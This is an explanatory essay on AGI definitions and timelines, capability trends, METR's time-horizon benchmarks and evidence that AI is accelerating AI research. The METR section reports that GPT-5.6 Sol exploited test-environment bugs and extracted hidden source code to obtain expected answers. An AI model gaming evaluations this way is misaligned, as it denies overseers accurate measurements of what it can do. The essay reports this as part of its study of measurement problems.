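# Near-term artificial general intelligence and the case for ranking its risks first

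## What is near-term AGI, and which community is meant?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans. There is no agreement that any existing system qualifies, but the leading AI companies are openly trying to build one. Some members of two overlapping communities, the effective altruists and the rationalists, think the companies could succeed within a few years. Many of them also think donors and graduates should put the dangers of AGI, which in their view include human extinction, ahead of pandemics, nuclear war, climate change and global poverty when choosing where to give and what to work on.

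The word "general" distinguishes AGI from older software, such as a chess program that can only play chess. In *A 15-year search for the world's most pressing problem*, Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, calls such systems narrow and contrasts them with an AI that can learn a wide range of tasks the way a person can. People agree on this rough idea of AGI, but not on anything more specific.

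### Where people set the bar

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold for AGI at the cognitive abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides human cognition into ten abilities, including reasoning, memory and hearing, and tests each with methods adapted from the psychology of human intelligence. Each ability counts for a tenth of the total score, and a system must score 100% to qualify as AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27%, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57%; both got zero for storing new long-term memories. Those models are now outdated, but the scoring method makes the definition unusually clear. A system that passed could still lack the know-how of a tax lawyer or a chip designer, because the definition deliberately excludes specialised, economically valuable skills. It also excludes acting on one's own initiative, and *Definitional alignment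 before capability alignment* (2026) criticises it for not stating whether good performance under prompting is enough.

In *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, written for 80,000 Hours, Qureshi (2026) defines AGI as AI that can compete with people in nearly all mental work, or at least in the most economically valuable kinds, such as advanced research or running a business. An AI might meet this definition but fail the psychologists' tests, for example because its hearing was poor. The reverse is also possible.

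In *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) prefers to forecast "transformative AI", an AI that could take over the world if its goals went wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. This is a much higher bar. He also mentions a February 2026 article in *Nature* arguing that the best AI of the time already counted as AGI. Ord disagrees but concedes that the question was already debatable. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see plainly from the valley but have trouble saying when they have entered.

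Some researchers would stop measuring AI against humans altogether. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human cognition is not general, and favours measuring how fast a system adapts to new tasks.

Forecasts of AGI depend heavily on how it is defined. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would outperform humans at every task and, separately, when every occupation would become fully automatable. As a group, the respondents gave even odds of the first by 2047 and the second by 2116, as the AI Futures Project notes in *AI Futures Model* (2025). Occupations are made up of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together. The 69-year gap probably owes a lot to the wording of the questions.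 Whatever the cause, a forecast of "AGI by 2047" means little unless the forecaster says which definition of AGI it uses.

### Three milestones, two of them narrow

The AI Futures Project is the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario from April 2025 about AI companies automating their own research. Its members now use "AGI" only as a loose label for a set of developments, and forecast more precise milestones instead.

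The first is the Automated Coder. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) places this milestone at the point where the leading AI company, if it had to choose, would lose its human programmers rather than stop using AI for coding. Under the group's formal definition, the company's work would go as fast with no human programmers and an AI using 5% of its computing power as it would with human programmers and no AI. A company past this point might still keep its programmers, since people and AI together could do better than either alone.

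AI research requires both coding and what the group calls research taste, the skill of picking a direction, deciding which experiments deserve scarce computing power and working out what the results mean. A Superhuman AI Researcher has both. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) put the threshold at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI.

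Both milestones are narrow, so an AI could reach them and still be a mediocre doctor or a terrible negotiator. The third milestone, Top-Expert-Dominating AI, is general and means AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. By the group's formal definition, such a system could fully automate 95% of the remote jobs in today's United States, given three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. This milestone is the closest of the three to AGI. It is more demanding than many people's definition of AGI, but it still does not cover plumbing or nursing. Superintelligence goes further and means AI that is far better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks.

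People worried about general AI put so much effort into forecasting a narrow research tool because of recursive self-improvement. If AI does the research that produces better AI, the better AI can do the next round of research better, and each advance may speed up the next. Todd traces the idea to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, at the start of the field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, predicts that a Superhuman AI Researcher will quickly lead to Top-Expert-Dominating AI this way, though the definitions don't guarantee it. Mowshowitz also warns against picturing a single moment when the process switches on, but finds it useful to talk about a point where it has clearly begun.

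Takeoff speed is how fast AI, or its effects on the world, advances after such a milestone. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure among the rationalists, has argued for a fast takeoff, and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano wrote an influential case for a slower one. Most people assign probabilities to a range of speeds. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates the time between AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. He gives a 25% chance that it is under a year, 50% that it is under four years and 75% that it is under ten. Takeoff speed is separate from the date AGI arrives, so someone can expect AGI in 2028 followed by a couple of decades of slow, uneven change, or AGI in 2045 followed by upheaval within months.

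### What a timeline is

In this debate, a timeline is a person's probability distribution over the date when a stated milestone arrives. It gives some probability to 2029, some to 2030, and so on, with some left for "much later" and "never". Most listeners hear only one number from it. Here is an invented example.

| Period | Chance that AGI arrives in this period | Chance that it has arrived by the end of the period |
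|---|---|---|
| 2027–2028 | 2% | 2% |
| 2029 | 3% | 5% |
| 2030 | 5% | 10% |
| 2031 | 9% | 19% |
| 2032 | 12% | 31% |
| 2033 | 9% | 40% |
| 2034 | 6% | 46% |
| 2035 | 5% | 51% |
| 2036–2040 | 17% | 68% |
| 2041–2060 | 18% | 86% |
| After 2060, or never | 14% | – |

The most likely single year is 2032, with 12%. The later rows hold more probability in total, but it is spread over many years. The median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not, falls in 2035. There is a 10% chance of arrival by the end of 2030. This forecaster could truthfully give a journalist any of these three figures, and the resulting headlines would seem to report three different people's forecasts.

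The most likely year comes before the median because the distribution has a long right tail. AGI cannot arrive in the past but can arrive arbitrarily late, so the probability is concentrated in the near years and then declines over decades. The forecaster in the table gives a 69% chance that 2032 will end without AGI, so that outcome would not show that the forecast was wrong. "A 10% chance by 2030" describes only the early part of the distribution and fits a median of 2035 or 2060 equally well. That early part may matter more than the median to someone deciding whether to prepare for a disaster.

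Real timelines have this shape. Ord reproduces Daniel Kokotajlo's early-2026 timeline for Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, thought 2028 was the most likely year but gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. His median was 2030, and his 10th to 90th percentile range ran from 2027 to some time after 2050.

Newspapers have tripped over exactly this. In January 2026 several of them reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of the world. The AI Futures Project, in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), replied that The Guardian, The Independent and others had set the group's old most likely year beside a newer model's output at median settings, and had taken one member's settings for Kokotajlo's view. Kokotajlo's own median had moved, from 2028 to the end of 2030, so there was a real delay under the muddled one. (The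 group has since moved sharply the other way, and in November 2026 its forecasters said that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027.)

The meaning of "short" has also changed. Ord cites the policy researcher Helen Toner's observation that before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, a short timeline meant something like 10 to 20 years, which is now considered long.

### The effective altruists and the rationalists

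Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and argument to find where money and careers do the most good. It took shape around 2009, when Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to give a substantial part of their income to effective charities. Comparisons like Todd's drew people in. British and American public bodies will spend over $1 million to save a life, while GiveWell, a nonprofit that evaluates charities, has found some that can save a child's life for about $3,000.

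Effective altruists also compare whole problems, which they call cause areas, by their scale, neglectedness (how few resources they get) and tractability (how much of the problem extra resources would solve). According to Todd, this led 80,000 Hours from global health to factory farming, where the number of animals is vast and the funding tiny. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute then argued that future generations matter and that there could be very many of them. This drew attention to existential risks, meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. 80,000 Hours was writing about catastrophic pandemics by 2014.

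Rationalists worried about AI from the beginning of their community, whereas effective altruists mostly came to the issue after comparing it with other causes. The rationalist community grew up online in the late 2000s around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded for people who wanted to reason better. In 2000 he had helped to set up an institute to hasten the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and within a few years he had shifted its focus to the danger of such AI. The two groups share many members, and neither has an official set of views.

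80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI at the top of its list of the world's most pressing problems since 2016, though it didn't narrow its whole strategy to focus on AGI until 2025. Todd recalls that in 2016 an AI had just mastered the board game Go much sooner than expected, and that the arrival of machines smarter than humans looked like one of the biggest events in history, whenever it came.

Few experts then thought it would come soon. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed machine learning researchers, who gave even odds of AI outperforming humans at all tasks within 45 years and automating all human jobs within 120. An earlier poll, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), found somewhat shorter expectations, with even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. Its respondents also put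 the chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome for humanity at about one in three. The ranking therefore predates widespread belief that AGI is near and cannot have rested on that belief alone.

### Two claims that people run together

One claim is that AGI may come soon, and evidence about AI systems bears on it directly. The other is that the risks of AGI therefore deserve more money and effort than other problems. The second claim depends on how dangerous AGI would be, how much good an extra dollar or researcher would do, what the same dollar would achieve against malaria, and how much weight to give different lives.

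Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, lists the views that many people in these communities have come to share: AI will soon automate most of the work of building better AI, this will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very soon after it arrives. A donor could accept all three predictions and still not know what to fund.

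Many people hold the second claim, or something close to it, without much confidence in the first. 80,000 Hours did in 2016. Ord's median date for transformative AI is 2038, with about a one in five chance that it arrives in the next five years, yet Ord still works on AI risk. Qureshi argues that less advanced systems could already help malicious people design biological weapons. That might be reason enough to prioritize AI risks, even for a reader who does not expect AGI soon.

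A person can also expect AGI soon without ranking its risks first. An engineer at an AI company may expect AGI in 2028 and look forward to it, believing that the risks are small or that the companies can handle them. A health economist may accept both the early date and the danger but keep funding malaria nets, because she doubts that her money would make AI safer and knows roughly what it does against malaria. In *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems*, 80,000 Hours admits that AI progress might plateau, that the risks might be lower than it thinks, or that other issues might be more pressing. A plateau would undercut the early date, but the other two possibilities could be true even if AGI arrived next year.

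## What do the trends in AI capability show?

The case for early AGI rests mostly on trends. AI systems have improved quickly for years, the computing power and money behind them are still growing, and a few more years at this pace would produce systems that many people would call AGI. Benjamin Todd made this argument in 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* in March 2025 and revised it in October 2026.

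### Four drivers, and what limits them

Todd attributes recent progress to larger base models, reinforcement learning, longer thinking time and agent scaffolding, and expects all four to keep working until at least 2028.

Pretraining produces a base model. A neural network predicts pieces of text, and the training software adjusts the network's internal values after each prediction, trillions of times. More computing power, or compute, allows a bigger network and more data. The compute that companies use to train leading models has grown more than fourfold a year, and better algorithms have made each unit of compute about three times as effective each year. Together, these trends increase what Todd calls effective compute twelvefold a year. Over five years, that is an increase of about 250,000 times, roughly the same as from GPT-2, which in 2019 could barely stay on topic for two paragraphs,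 to GPT-4 in 2023. Todd expects a second increase of that size by about 2028. Scaling up pretraining still improves models, and a larger run is the leading explanation for the strong results of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026. But companies now scale up pretraining more slowly because they have found better uses for the compute.

The main trend is the use of reinforcement learning to train models to reason. Developers give a model problems with checkable answers, let it write out its reasoning, and adjust it towards the reasoning that led to correct answers. GPT-4 did little better than random guessing on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. OpenAI's o1, which added this training in late 2024, scored 70%, about the level of people with PhDs in the relevant fields. The correct solutions can also serve as training data for the next model, which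 eases the shortage of new text. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny share of training compute, so companies could expand it very fast. It now uses more than half, so it can only grow about as fast as total training compute.

Longer thinking time means letting the finished model write more before it answers. GPT-4o could usefully reason for the equivalent of about a minute, and o1 for about an hour. In 2026, AI models wrote over 100 billion tokens (word fragments) to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous questions in mathematics. Todd equates that to a thousand years of human thought.

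Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and a memory and lets it plan, act, look at the result and plan again. Small gains in the reliability of each step make an agent much more likely to finish a long job. An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes a 20-step job about 12% of the time, while one at 99% completes it about 82% of the time. In early 2025 Todd wrote that agents worked "a bit". By early 2026 many software engineers relied on them.

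These trends depend on compute, which requires money, chips and electricity. Money may be the easiest of these limits to overcome. Todd estimates that a 2028-sized training run would cost around $10 billion, which Google, Microsoft or Meta could pay out of profits. Another hundredfold increase would take trillions. The leading AI companies now have sales of about $100 billion a year, and if sales grew a little over threefold annually, they would reach $10 trillion around 2030. This projection is hard to rely on, though, because Todd himself thinks only something close to AGI could earn that much.

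Chip supply is harder to expand. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes all the leading AI chips, and AI already takes about half of its most advanced capacity, so after one more doubling, supply could grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch firm, ASML, which might be able to support only 20% more chips a year from 2029. If chips also get 30% more efficient each year, compute would grow by about 50% a year, compared with three- to fivefold a year recently. AI chips are also on course to use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold expansion would need at least 40%. Research staff are scarce too. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in early 2025, and the field cannot repeat that growth many times.

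Todd expects these limits to take effect between 2028 and 2032. If growth in both compute and the research workforce slowed sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven, unless AI had by then become good enough to do the research itself. The trends therefore support a forecast of fast progress for two or three more years, but extending that forecast to 2035 requires some further reason.

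### How METR measures time horizon

Growing inputs do not show how capable the resulting systems will be. The most cited measure of capability in this debate comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed rating an AI by the length of the tasks it can finish, where length is the time a skilled human needs.

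METR collects self-contained tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a computer can mark. It pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do them against the clock, and takes a type of average (the geometric mean) of the successful times. It then runs each AI model six times on each task and fits a curve to the results. In simplified form the curve is

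p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where p is the chance that the model succeeds at a task that takes a human time t, and k sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h the chance is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the point where (t/h)^k equals 1/4, and it is always shorter. It can be much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 14 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

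METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long the AI works on them. The AI usually finishes several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, even though it is about 50% overall. GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours in METR's first measurement, always succeeded at a third of tasks of about that length, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are based on newcomers, such as a freelancer in the first week of a contract, who take longer than people familiar with the project.

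### The series so far

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 hours | 1.2–3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours | 8.5–55 hours |

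Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which re-measured recent models on a larger set of tasks, still found a doubling time of 196 days for the whole period, but 131 days for models since 2023 and 89 days for models since 2024. The usual summary is that the doubling time has fallen from seven months to about four. Some of the fall comes from the change in tasks, because on the older set the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89.

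*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analyses 228 tasks and 26 AIs and finds that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI, while above half an hour difficulty rises steadily with length. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could account for some of the apparent speed of progress between GPT-4 and early 2025. It cannot explain the later growth from o3's two hours to Mythos Preview's sixteen, which was entirely in the range where difficulty rises with length. That growth amounts to three doublings in eleven months, or one every 3.7 months.

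Separate British data show a trend in the same direction. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated in February 2026 that the 80% horizon on the institute's own cybersecurity tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of eight months. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 have since performed well above the faster trend.

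But METR has been running out of long tasks. Its suite had only 31 that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed humans on just five of those and estimated the rest. It now warns that any figure above 16 hours is unreliable, which is why the Mythos Preview result is given as "at least". Cheating adds to the uncertainty. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs in the test environment more often than any public model METR had tested in the same set-up. In one case it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated a horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted the cheating as failure, 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, and over 270 hours if it counted them as success, but it does not endorse any of these figures.

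In November 2026 METR released a harder suite, with much longer and more open-ended tasks. In its report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that capabilities are getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months.

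### Extending the line

For AI to do a month's work, about 167 hours, the length of task it can complete would have to double about 3.4 times from Mythos Preview's 16 hours. That would take about 14 months if it doubles every four months, or 24 months if it doubles every seven. The table adds two other starting points: the working-week figure for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, and the roughly three-hour tasks that Todd says the best models could do at 80% reliability that month.

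| Starting point | Doublings to 167 hours | Date at four-month doubling | Date at seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours at 50%, March 2026 | 3.4 | spring 2027 | early 2028 |
| 40 hours at 50%, September 2026 | 2.1 | spring 2027 | late 2027 |
| 3 hours at 80%, September 2026 | 5.8 | summer 2028 | early 2030 |

The choice of reliability matters more than the choice of model. Requiring 80% reliability instead of 50% adds more than a year to the forecast at the faster rate and about two years at the slower. The wide error bars make a smaller difference. The Mythos Preview interval runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, and at the faster rate AI would reach month-long tasks in 17 months from the low end or 6 months from the high end, a gap of 11 months. Reaching tasks that take a working year would require another 3.6 doublings. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon*, an earlier primer by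 Todd, gave a good chance of agents that could finish multi-week projects by 2028. AI progress looks roughly in line with that forecast, or a little ahead of it at 50% reliability.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time holds, but it could lengthen or shorten. *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicted a return to the slower pace in 2026 or 2027, arguing that the speed-up came from reinforcement learning growing from a tiny base. METR's November figures do not show this slowdown yet, but the reasoning is sound, and reinforcement learning has now used up that easy growth. Todd reports the opposite view, which many people hold: an AI that has learned to plan and fix its own mistakes over several weeks should also manage several months, so the doubling time should shorten. A reader replied under Todd's article that a junior programmer who can build a feature alone over a few weeks is not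 necessarily ready to design and steer a project of a million lines. That seems right about people, but nobody yet has enough long tasks to check whether it is true of AI.

The bigger assumption is that the tasks stay the same in kind. An AI that could do month-long METR tasks would be able to write and debug a great deal of software from a clear specification, but it might still fall well short of AGI, which has to handle nearly all cognitive work.

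### Other measures

Broader tests show a similar acceleration. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines 37 benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI looked for acceleration on four measures and found strong evidence of it on three: the index, METR's time horizon and a set of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models appear to be the cause. The three measures overlap, so they are weaker evidence than three independent measures would be. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR is unsure what caused the acceleration on Anthropic's in-house version of the index.

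ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out by trial and error. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every puzzle, but the leading models scored under 1%. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard set-up and a near-perfect score with custom software connecting it to the puzzles (Buntz, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark*). The difference suggests that quite a lot of what looks like missing ability can come from how the model is connected to the task.

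AI has advanced furthest in mathematics. In August 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had solved nearly all of even the benchmark's hardest tier. Epoch AI has moved on to a collection of 50 unsolved research problems, six of which AI had solved by that month. The same month OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved over 100 open problems. These results refute the old objection that language models only repeat their training data, because nobody had written these proofs before.

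It is harder to say how much faster AI is improving in general. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that we have no proper scale for measuring this. One degree Celsius is the same temperature difference anywhere on a thermometer, but no unit of AI capability has this property, so whether progress looks exponential depends on what someone chose to plot. This is a good reason not to read much into the shape of a curve, but it doesn't cast doubt on the fact that AI can now do week-long software tasks that it could not do a year ago.

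### From benchmarks to real work

AI's progress in mathematics and coding may not carry over to other work. Reinforcement learning and benchmarks both need answers that a computer can check quickly, so AI companies have been training hardest on the tasks that are easiest to measure. Todd considers this the strongest case against AGI by 2030. If AI stays poor at vague, long-running work that depends on a lot of context, people will still limit how fast work gets done. For example, a programmer who spends half the day coding and codes ten times faster with AI gets only about 1.8 times as much done overall.

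METR's own findings give this some support. Its agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic tests. METR's *Notes* describe a March 2026 check of AI-written code that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a popular programming benchmark. The software's maintainers would have rejected about half of it. Ability also varies greatly by field. In a 2025 follow-up, METR found that horizons for operating a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks.

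The November 2026 suite includes work that calls for judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing evaluations is close to AI researchers' daily work, so that failure is directly relevant to whether AI can take over AI research. Todd replies that METR has found similar rates of progress on its messier tasks, from a lower starting point. If so, messy work delays AGI without preventing it, and the length of the delay depends on how far performance on messy tasks lags behind, which nobody has measured well.

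*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares AI performance on benchmarks with performance on real work. Naam's figures, based on data OpenAI and Google have published about real tasks inside the companies, imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. He compares these with a METR-style horizon of 26.7 hours, which he reconstructs from scores on the Epoch index, and gets gaps of 133 and 177 times. Most of the difference comes from the reconstruction, since the gaps would be about 15 and 20 times if he used the three hours that Todd reports from METR's suite. The comparison may also be uneven because some company tasks may have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam addresses, whereas METR's task lengths come mostly from people who succeeded. Even so, a fifteenfold gap is about four doublings, or well over a year of progress at the current rate.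 Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend would predict. If that slowdown continued, it would be a more serious problem for the extrapolation than the gap itself.

Models are unreliable even on the tidy tasks. In September 2026 the best models had a 50% time horizon of more than 16 hours on METR's suite, but an 80% horizon of only two or three hours, and Todd notes that some jobs need very high reliability. METR does not publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. METR expects the 99% horizon to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have risen at similar rates. The 50% horizon may be what matters for an assistant whose work someone checks, but an AI that replaces a worker has to be right far more often, because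 nobody is there to catch its occasional absurd mistakes.

The best-known disagreement between benchmark results and practice is now mostly of historical interest. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well. METR chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. They took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. By February 2026 METR (2026) had newer data pointing to a speed-up. It could not tell how large the speed-up was, partly because many programmers no longer wanted to submit tasks that they might have to do without AI, and those were probably the tasks where AI helped most. Todd still cites the original trial as a reason to distrust programmers' own estimates of how much AI speeds them up.

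## Is AI already speeding up AI research?

People who expect fast progress to continue after chips, electricity and staff run short usually expect AI to take over the research. Automated research would also bring AGI nearer. If it doubled the pace, ten years of progress would take five, or less if the pace kept rising. The AI Futures Project bases its November 2026 forecast largely on one report about how fast one company is improving its models.

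AI already does a good deal of the work in AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company now has an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help, but fail about 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up by less than the growth in its counts of code and experiments, but how much less is hard to determine.

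### What METR found at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts that they interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free.

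METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's in-house version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure depends partly on unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models' scores alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview, with steady progress before and after it, but that the unreleased models' scores rule this out.

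When METR pooled models from all developers, the speed-up fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Anthropic may also simply have sped up more than the others.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but thinks other factors did more to start it in late 2025. Progress can speed up for other reasons, as it did when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI found that their scores rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. METR also found that AI cannot yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life". Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building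 AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which readers would need to judge what caused the speed-up. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work.

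Published evidence therefore supports the benchmark acceleration, while the 80% figure rests mostly on METR's judgement. METR isn't obviously inclined to find speed-ups, since it also ran the 2025 trial in which AI slowed programmers down. The latest result surprised several people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. In METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple in speed by 2029. Superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 8%.

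Anthropic had come close to the same conclusion. Its safety policy sets a threshold at progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, provided that AI is a plausible cause. In August the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and described a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

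### How much faster would the researchers have to be?

Doubling overall progress requires a much bigger change in individual researchers' work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates how much bigger. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

The calculation starts from effective compute, which combines training compute and software improvements. Researchers improve only the software. If training compute grows at its usual rate, doubling the overall rate of progress requires software to supply its usual share, s, plus all the extra. Software progress must then go (1 + s)/s times as fast, which is 3 times if s is a half and 2.5 times if s is two-thirds. Cotra's figure is about 2.5 to 3 times, which she widens to 2 to 3 because the size of the speed-up and AI's part in it are both uncertain. The assumption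 about training compute looks safe, given METR's findings.

Software progress in turn needs both labour and experiment compute, because researchers have to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally:

pace of software progress = √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute stays on its normal path, doubling the pace of research takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times, so the labour uplift is about 4 to 9 times. This estimate also assumes equal weights for labour and experiment compute, but the assumption about compute's path is more doubtful.

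Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner. Companies normally make up for this by hiring more people and buying more chips. But the human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to supply more and more labour to keep progress at double speed. Cotra guesses that after several months the uplift must be about 10 times, but says it could be substantially more or less.

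Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside. This differs from giving each researcher nine extra colleagues, who would need managing and would get in each other's way. Greenblatt gives a similar definition in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*. At a fourfold uplift, Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI tools and having all its technical staff work four times as fast without AI. The speed-up has to cover meetings and thinking as well as coding.

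This is an extraordinary claim, and Cotra's arithmetic alone cannot establish it. The calculation works backwards from METR's result, so any error in the twofold figure, or in how much of it AI caused, grows at each step. The one piece of direct evidence Cotra cites is an informal report from Anthropic staff that internal models make them about 12 times faster.

### Tadepalli's reply

The 12-fold figure comes from Slack polls in which staff picked an emoji to show how much the latest model sped up their work. METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Karthik Tadepalli at first largely endorsed METR's findings, but by 22 November he doubted them. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that the uplift is implausibly large and that AI probably caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks.

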